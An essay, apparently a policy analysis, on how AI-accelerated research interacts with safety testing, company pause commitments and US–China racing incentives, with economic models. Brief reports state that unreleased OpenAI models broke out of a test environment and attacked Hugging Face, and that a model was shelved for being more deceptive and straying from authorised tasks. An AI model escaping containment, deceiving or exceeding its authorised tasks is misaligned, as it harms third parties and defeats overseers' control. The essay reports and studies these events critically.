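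As AI improves, some human work will disappear from research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by dividing research into tasks that are all necessary and shrinking the share that only people can do as AI becomes more capable. Better AI won't remove an approval step, because a person does it by the company's choice. As other human tasks disappear, approvals will cause a growing share of the remaining delay.

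### Checks that nobody waits for

OpenAI staff have described removing this kind of wait. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team there spent five months building an internal software product without writing any code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote about a million lines, and the team merged roughly 1,500 changes. The team grew from three engineers to seven, and their capacity to check the product soon became the bottleneck. They gave almost all the reviewing to other agents, made human review optional, and kept very few checks that could block new code.

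Lopopolo explains that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Single runs of Codex regularly lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept, so an approval needed halfway through could have delayed the work until morning. Lopopolo adds that having so few blocking checks would be irresponsible where code arrives slowly. The product was an early version with hundreds of users inside OpenAI, and the team could presumably reverse most bad changes without much harm. That is less true of mistakes in training a frontier model.

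A company could treat its six-week test in the same way and develop the next generation while the test runs. This saves nearly all the time that skipping the test would save. But if research moves at three times the old speed, the results arrive when the model's successor is finished, and at nine times the old speed, they arrive when its third successor is finished. The test doesn't stop development unless someone reads the results and decides to act on them, and by then the company may have to withdraw a model that its staff rely on and discard others built with its help.

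Companies sometimes act on late results, as OpenAI did when monitoring led it to pause internal use of its model for long tasks, so non-blocking tests are worth having. But when research moves faster, a company has to discard more work if it acts on a bad result, which gives it more reason to explain the result away.

### If computing power sets the pace

AI progress also depends on experiments, which need computing power, or *compute*. If an experiment has to wait a week for compute, a person can spend a day of that week reviewing it without delaying it. Human approvals may then slow research very little, even if AI can write the code in minutes.

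In the 24-week example, suppose that 12 of the 18 weeks outside testing go to computation that AI can't shorten. If AI makes the other six weeks of work three times as fast, the generation takes 20 weeks and testing takes up 30% of that time, instead of half. Even if AI reduced those six weeks to nothing, testing would take up only a third.

How far this protects human checkpoints depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists would measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, between compute and research labour, whether human or AI. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers can largely make up for scarce compute by designing better experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and most extra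 ideas can't be tested until more compute is available. If σ is zero, research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions.

A common formula for the total research effort from compute *K* and labour *L*, with equal weights, is

[½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows how much research effort rises if AI multiplies labour but compute stays the same, starting with one unit of each. (The formula doesn't work at exactly 0 or 1, so those rows use the values it approaches.)

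| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **0.7** | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| **1** | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| **2.58** | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

The 0.7 is an estimate for US manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI, which used the figure to suggest that compute might limit AI research too. Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI, and manufacturing may not be a good guide to AI research.

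*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Under the paper's first model, this is evidence that compute easily substitutes for researchers, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

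Their second model is based on how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even as compute got cheaper. The second model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in economic theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Depending on the model used, the same 27 yearly observations suggest that AI labour could either speed research up enormously with the compute companies already have or hardly speed it up at all.

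The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10%. The two sources may define the categories differently, and an error that was the same every year wouldn't affect σ. But if the ratio changed much over the decade, both estimates of σ could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings "inconclusive".

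Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help with research is strong enough to keep speeding up progress without more staff or chips. They assume that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort put into improving them have both been tripling each year, which gives a return to research of 1. On their measure, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%. For the process to sustain itself, each extra point on an index of AI capability then has to raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been increasing.

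Even if the 15% threshold isn't reached, leads may keep shrinking, because companies are also adding chips and staff. But progress may come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these already reach 50% of the chip's potential, AI can at most double their efficiency. Once AI has made the easy gains, the parts of research that it can't improve limit progress again.

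The value of 1 in the table is a middle case. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of this type, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI quadruples effective labour and compute stays the same, progress only slightly more than doubles. To quadruple progress, the company has to quadruple its research compute as well. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add compute this way, in which case AI accounts for less than half of the company's recent speed-up, rather than the 80% METR estimated.

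If compute is that important, so is its supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total number of AI chips, adjusted for performance, grows about 3.3-fold a year, but more ideas from AI can't suddenly speed up that growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts a major upgrade to a chip factory at about two years and Meta's planned Hyperion data centre at four to five. A company can move chips from serving customers to research much sooner, but it loses revenue. AI systems doing research need chips too, and Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

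The compute argument is a better defence of human approvals than of complete halts. If a company always has other approved experiments ready to run, its machines stay busy while someone reviews the next one. If it stops all research for six weeks, its chips, which are its scarcest resource, sit idle. A pause that holds back only one model falls in between, since the chips can do other work. Anthropic expects compute to determine the pace if AI ever takes over development completely. Even then, human approvals would cause little delay only if people reviewed work at least as fast as the machines completed it.

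### If the leader speeds up more than its rivals

The lead calculation also assumed that both companies speed up equally. If the leader's research doubles in speed and the rival's doesn't, a 12-week lead grows to 24 weeks after another 12 weeks of work. A six-week stop then shortens the lead by a quarter, and the leader can regain the lost time in six weeks. If the leader is four times as fast as its rival, it can do so in two weeks. In general, a leader that is *r* times as fast as its rival adds *r* − 1 weeks to its lead for each week of work, so it adds nothing when the two are equally fast.

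Anthropic thinks some of its advantages grow in this way. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in November, the company describes "compute multipliers", improvements that let it train the same model with less compute. A fourfold multiplier, for example, lets it use 25 units of compute instead of 100. Anthropic says these multipliers are hard for competitors to replicate, build on each other, and will eventually be discovered by Claude on its own. The mechanism is plausible, though Anthropic has obvious reasons to describe its advantages this way.

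Automating research has not yet produced a runaway leader, if Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rivals are automating their research too, and their engineers can learn from a released model or, where its terms allow, use it in their own work. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A leader could limit how much rivals gain by keeping its best model for internal use, but pausing to test that model before deploying it internally would then slow the growth of its lead. Faster research seems more likely to help a leader against a company a year behind than against one that is already close.

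### When skipping a test costs time

Skipping a test can also cause delays later. Suppose that skipping it saves six weeks but sometimes lets through a fault that forces the company to rebuild the model. At the old speed, rebuilding takes 18 weeks, so skipping the test loses time on average if the chance of such a fault is more than one in three. At three times the speed, rebuilding takes only six weeks, so skipping the test saves time on average unless the fault is certain. If rebuilding is the only consequence of a fault, the company therefore risks losing less time by skipping tests when research is faster.

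Faster research doesn't reduce some consequences of a failure, such as an official investigation or the loss of a large customer. If a serious failure also shuts the company down for 12 weeks, the threshold is one in three again at three times the speed and 43% at nine times. So a company that expects a long shutdown after a failure has a reason to keep its tests even when AI can repair the model quickly.

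Lopopolo describes a small version of both effects. The OpenAI team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up poor code its agents had written. As the code grew, the team couldn't keep up, so it wrote its standards into the codebase and had other agents look for violations and propose repairs. People can now review most of those repairs in under a minute. This kind of clean-up works when someone can describe the fault in advance. It would be much less useful against a model that had learned to hide its mistakes, and several later models could inherit the habit before anyone noticed.

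## Have companies shortened testing or loosened their promises to stop?

Some testers now get days with a new model, while others once had months, and Anthropic has withdrawn its main promise to pause. But in 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI halted work or held back models when no law required it, and sometimes when their own rules didn't require it either.

### From six months to a few days

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, they had only days with o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google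 and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who thought the company should be getting "more cautious, not less". It also reports that some researchers no longer saw rigorous tests of whether models could help with biological weapons.

OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests on nearly final versions of its models. This could explain part of the change, since a program can run and mark thousands of test questions in hours. GPT-4's six months may also have been unusually long because its testers had to invent many of their methods. But automated tests mostly find what their designers thought to look for. Anthropic's one-day gate for Mythos Preview, for example, missed the model's worst behaviour.

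New models were also arriving too quickly for a six-month test. That same month, OpenAI set a threshold for dangerously fast progress at a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and gave four weeks as an example. A generation therefore took about 20 weeks in 2024, so a test as long as GPT-4's would have ended after the next model was ready.

By July 2026, some outside testers had the same complaint about the industry more widely. They told Axios for its article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies were giving them far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model, with capped usage, which further limited how much they could test. Cost was also a problem. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a harder version of one cybersecurity test would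 require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the short windows on companies giving access voluntarily, so that testers "have to stay on their good side". That may also be why so few testers complain by name. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4 and has widened the range of groups involved. Total outside testing could therefore have grown while each group's time shrank.

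Outsiders can't check whether companies have shortened testing, because companies rarely publish how long each test took or how many people worked on it. The interval between model generations is also hard to measure, since each company decides what to call a new model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the step from 6 to 6.1 is probably not a full generation.

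More time before release wouldn't have solved every problem either. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. On this view, Anthropic's one-day gate before internal use may be more useful than an extra week before release.

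Testing less often can also make the tests better. Anthropic's first scaling policy required a full round of tests every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. It then changed the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one encouraged rushed work. A company trying to save effort would have made the same change, so we can't tell from the interval alone whether the tests improved.

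### What the companies had promised by the end of 2025

OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, days after the Financial Times story. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. Under a new clause, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

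*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked the change to commercial pressure to release models quickly. The last condition limits the damage. Two companies that both followed it could not lead each other to keep lowering their safeguards, because neither could go below the other. But one careless company could lead both to lower their safeguards almost to its own level, if they judged the added risk to be small.

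OpenAI also promised to stop in some circumstances. One of the three areas it tracks is AI self-improvement, where a model reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist or if it causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard.

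*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that both conditions come too late and that nobody can measure them properly. The second does seem late, because if a generation takes four weeks and "several months" means three, OpenAI could produce three generations before it had to stop. The post proposes a halt once models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, and it wants an independent body to judge when that happens. This threshold would be easier to check, but a model could be good at long tasks without speeding up research fivefold.

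The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticized the company for also downgrading or removing some of the risks it used to track. However strict its wording, a promise to stop protects against less if it covers fewer dangers.

Anthropic's written rules were stricter. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to deploy or even store a model that had crossed a danger threshold only if the matching safeguards were in place. If they weren't ready, Anthropic had to find temporary measures that reduced the risk enough. If it couldn't, it had to withdraw the model, and it would pause the training of comparable or stronger models until security was good enough.

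Even this policy included a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the danger. If it did, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The May 2025 version also made one requirement easier to meet. Anthropic's third level of safeguards, ASL-3, includes protection against theft of a model's weights, and the company no longer required that protection to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the relevant dangers came mostly from outside users. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The reasoning may be sound, but the timing invites some suspicion.

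The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two capability levels for AI research. A model reaches the first if it has helped accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The company then has to approve a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or deploys it internally on a large scale. Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because some protections do little for society if only one company has them.

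By the end of 2025, then, all three companies had written down some way to do less if their rivals did less.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. According to GovAI, the new version dropped the commitment to pause but didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

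Anthropic's reason resembled the reasoning in the payoff tables for two companies deciding whether to test. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

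This is a serious argument, and it would be odd to promise a pause that made the world more dangerous. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that convincingly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too. Anthropic gave up that possible benefit before finding out whether it was real. It could have kept the promise and relied on its old footnote if a reckless competitor appeared.

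Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It counts AI research as automated if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also does so if AI progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic expects it to be, and automation is a plausible main cause.

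"Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one year. If computing power and better algorithms used to give a ninefold improvement each year, progressing twice as fast would give about an 81-fold improvement a year (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself to make progress twice as fast.

Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations once it has a model at this level, or will soon have one:

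- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach the same level. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed until it can or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make such an argument. It must then match their protections, and delay as needed to do so.

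Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest. They also don't apply if Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing. In a stag hunt, a company also needs some confidence in its rival before restraint is worthwhile, but how much it needs depends on the danger. Anthropic's policy requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, whether the danger is moderate or extreme.

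*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR had already found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed it, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But if American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor would soon follow. It may therefore have no duty to stop, even after crossing the threshold.

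Anthropic must still publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report covers a model at this level and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must show every section of the full version to at least one outside reviewer, who can publish criticism. It may split the sections among several reviewers. If the danger from the industry's models is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead by pointing to the risks its competitors pose, it must explain how their safeguards compare with its own. When that argument plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve the report.

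The approval is a human checkpoint, though the reviewers belong to Anthropic's own governance. The outside review mostly doesn't block decisions. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the company can decide before they finish, although it hopes to change this. If it starts using a riskier model internally between reports, it has 30 days from recognising the extra risk to publish an analysis. The May 2025 rules made both deployment and storage depend on finished safeguards, so the rewritten rules replaced some of that waiting with a requirement to explain.

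Anthropic revised the threshold again in July 2026. Steady or slowing progress no longer counts, even if it would have been much slower without AI. This made the threshold harder to reach, but Anthropic announced four months later that it had reached it. The company still listed the July version as current on 2 December. It has promised a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

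The three sets of rules compare like this:

| | When AI research counts as automated | What has to wait | If rivals have weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, July 2026** | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles because of AI | Development and deployment, but only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all close rivals are safe | No duty to delay |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress five times as fast for several months | Further development, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | May reduce its safeguards, but not to the rival's level |
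| **Google DeepMind, September 2025** | AI could do the work of any Google team improving AI | Release and large-scale internal deployment, until a safety case passes | May not adopt all the measures |

Anthropic's threshold is in one respect the easiest of the three to reach, because it requires only a doubling, while OpenAI's requires a fivefold increase. But OpenAI makes a firmer promise to stop once a model reaches its threshold. A company could therefore look stricter or laxer than another depending on whether a reader compares their thresholds or their promises to stop.

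### OpenAI reaches a limit of its own

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested OpenAI's promise. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought the company might already have passed its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, at which it had also pledged to halt development. A model reaches that threshold if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

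OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company suspended research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI restarted some of these runs under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

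On 7 August, OpenAI decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting for better security, but others had met the new standard and were running. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. If the monitoring raised an alarm about a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

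OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company began releasing the model within days, Fortune (2026) reported. Only about four weeks had passed since OpenAI first suspected the model was Critical.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads "halt further development until". The framework requires OpenAI to specify adequate safeguards before it resumes, and the company had been defining and installing new ones since July. On that reading, a partial, temporary stop could be enough. OpenAI wrote the standard itself and decided when it had met it. It had never promised to stop all work on a Critical model until outsiders were satisfied, though anyone who expected that would disagree that a partial stop was enough.

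In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework because its models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

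Both companies therefore changed their rules when the rules were about to matter. Competition is one possible explanation, because a promise to stop doesn't constrain a company until a model comes close to the threshold. Another is that the thresholds written in 2023 were guesses, and their flaws became clear only when real models got near them. Anthropic had made a similar change in 2024, when it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently should lead to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. It had concluded that the ability, at the level it first chose, wasn't dangerous enough to require them.

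The direction of a change helps to tell these explanations apart. A company that was only correcting bad guesses would presumably tighten some rules and loosen others, and OpenAI has proposed at least one stricter rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement could halt a model's development during training, earlier than most of the industry's existing checks. But OpenAI was still working on the framework, and it described full safety cases as a goal.

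On the same day, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that month that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

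OpenAI shelved the release of a finished model because of a bad result, despite having a planned date and several strong competitors. This is good evidence that competition doesn't always stop a company from holding back a model. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold this one back, since a deceptive model is a bad product. A harder test would be a model that customers would love but that might be dangerous to use for building its successor. We also can't tell from a shelved release how much the company's own research slowed.

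Anthropic has also been more cautious than its rules require. It dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but in November it postponed a training run although no policy required it to. Judging companies only by their written promises would therefore have been misleading in 2026. But a voluntary pause depends on executives' judgment at the time, and they can decide differently when a rival is closer.

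### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. In his account of the "race to the top", a company attracts recruits by adopting a safer practice. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Companies can also copy published safety techniques, and he hopes that discussing risks openly will improve public oversight.

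The mechanism is believable because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. If enough of those researchers care about safety, a company that cuts testing may lose people it needs to compete. The models of racing mostly leave this out. However, Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He admits that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, which speeds up the whole field.

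*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) focuses on that last point. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic pushes other companies both to race towards superintelligence and to be more responsible. He thinks this would be worthwhile if the practices at the "top" were enough to make superintelligence safe, but he considers them badly inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can set an example from second place.

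Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect, but he thinks candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise whatever they think the company wants to hear, which could lead its competitors to overestimate how much recruits care. He thinks the results are usually good anyway. His larger disagreement with Amodei is about how dangerous the technology is. Spreading good habits is worth a somewhat faster race if careful work can make the risk very small, as Amodei believes. Otherwise, better habits may only make people more comfortable with going too fast.

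Anthropic's policy includes a modest version of the race to the top. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime. Cheap improvements should therefore spread between companies more easily than long pauses.

Embedded evaluators are a recent example. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026, and within days the heads of xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for outside evaluators inside AI companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed this but asked for editorial independence and for rules against payments that depend on what the evaluators find. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent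 evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged the same on 12 September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI copied a competitor's practice in about two months, though in a weaker form. This practice was also easier to copy than a pause, because evaluators can watch a company's work without delaying it.

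## Why do governments resist pauses, and when do they impose them?

A government can order every AI company on its territory to wait at the same time, so that none of them falls behind the others. It can't give that order to companies abroad, and US officials have given this as their main reason for not slowing down. The US government nevertheless blocked or delayed several American models in 2026.

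### The case for not stopping

In early September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Two days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

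Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller version of this case in 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) summarises and criticises it. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would give a dictatorship so much coercive power that its rule might never end. He wanted the US to compete hard and stay ahead, partly for safety. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent made a similar point about bargaining in May, when he said he thought Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the US was ahead.

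People can accept this argument and still think AI is very dangerous. They may think any country that builds superintelligence risks losing control of it, but see little benefit in the US stopping if China takes the same risk a few months later. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, agrees with Anthropic's warning about recursive self-improvement, but thinks a global pause is impossible without Beijing's cooperation. In his view, China has shown some interest in safeguards mainly because they would reduce America's advantage.

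### How big the lead is

In November 2026, Amodei estimated that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He knows about Anthropic's unreleased models but not those of Chinese companies, so the real gap could be wider or narrower. Goldstein thinks the lead comes mainly from better access to computing power, which China is determined to match. Theft of a model's weights could also shorten the lead overnight, because the country that copied them wouldn't have to spend months training its own model.

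If the lead is 6 to 12 months, the US could stop completely for three months and still be 3 to 9 months ahead, even if China never slowed down. Bessent's argument therefore limits how long the US can pause alone, but it doesn't rule out a pause.

The best argument against pausing now is that the US should keep its lead for a later pause, when models are more dangerous and researchers can learn more from testing them. This is reasonable, but the lead makes people safer only if the US eventually uses it to pause. Faster research may have shortened the lead by then, and an official who thinks nothing matters more than staying ahead will probably find it no easier to stop.

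### The security dilemma

In a *security dilemma*, each state takes steps to protect itself that look threatening to the other, and both end up less safe. Suppose the US restricts chip exports to protect its lead. Chinese officials may see this as an attempt at dominance and put more money into chips and AI. American officials may then take that spending as proof that China is racing. This can happen even if neither country wanted a race.

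AI makes the dilemma worse because its power is hard to measure. A state can count its rival's missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two states could therefore go to war, each believing it was ahead and expecting to win. Each could also fear that the other's AI would soon find its nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from doing either, but a government might still act on a mistaken fear, especially in a crisis.

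Governments may also struggle to tell whether another state that has announced a pause is keeping it. Anthropic has warned that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo.

### A model of two states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing for a technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Unlike the teams in the 2013 race model, the states decide in every period whether to deploy what they have or wait until they understand it better.

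Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely. At level 2 it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, is between 0 and 1, so losing is always better than a disaster.

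If two states tied at level 2 both wait for full mastery, each loses half the time, so each has an expected payoff of −*e*/2, where *e* is enmity. If one instead tries the weaker version, it has a probability *r* of ending the race, by victory or disaster, and a probability *d* of causing a disaster. The chance of ending the race raises that state's expected payoff by *re*/2, and the risk of disaster lowers it by *d*, so trying is worthwhile if *re* is greater than 2*d*. In one of the paper's examples, *r* is 50% and *d* is 5%, so the two states wait for full mastery only if enmity is 0.2 or less.

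In the same example, the powerful version ends the race 95% of the time. The equations give these overall chances of disaster for tied states, depending on how dangerous that version is:

| Risk each time a state deploys the powerful version | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 9% | 9% |
| **25%** | 9% | 26% |
| **15%** | 16% | 16% |
| **8%** | 8% | 8% |

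In the top row, the powerful version is so dangerous that both states use the weaker one. (The overall risk is 9% rather than 5% because there can be several attempts.) If enmity is 0.3 and engineers reduce the danger of the powerful version from 25% to 15%, the states switch to it and the overall risk nearly doubles. The powerful version's danger has to fall to about 8% before the race is as safe as it was originally. People take more risks when each one becomes safer, which economists call *risk compensation*.

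States that are more hostile to each other do gain from the same improvement, because at an enmity of 0.6 they were already using the powerful version at 25%. Higher enmity never makes the race safer in this model. The table's figures also hold only if states settle on the safest stable outcome. Wherever the table shows 9%, both states deploying the powerful version would also be stable, so each has to trust the other to hold back, as in a stag hunt.

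The other surprising result is that a race can become safer when a state that is behind catches up. In a second example, a basic version of the technology has an 11% risk of disaster for a state that has only just learned to build it, but a 1% risk for a state one level further on. A laggard that would hate to lose may deploy it anyway, since waiting probably means losing. If it catches up, it can get the same capability with much less danger. But a laggard that is too weak to have much chance of winning, or that wouldn't mind losing so much, waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up.

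This counts against the idea that any American lead is good for safety. A country less than a year behind still seems able to compete, so if enmity is high, a narrow US lead could be more dangerous than either a very long lead or none. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may work better than trying to change the gap, and they don't conclude that anyone should help China catch up.

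The model leaves out one of the main disadvantages of waiting, which is slower learning. Its states learn equally fast whether or not they deploy, so their only risk in waiting is that the other side will deploy first. A company that delays using a new AI system internally also learns more slowly, because the system would have helped with its research. The model also doesn't cover officials who think losing would be as bad as a disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that such officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

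### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end in the US losing, a war that might turn nuclear, or humanity losing control of AI. In the last case, it would hardly matter which country built the AI.

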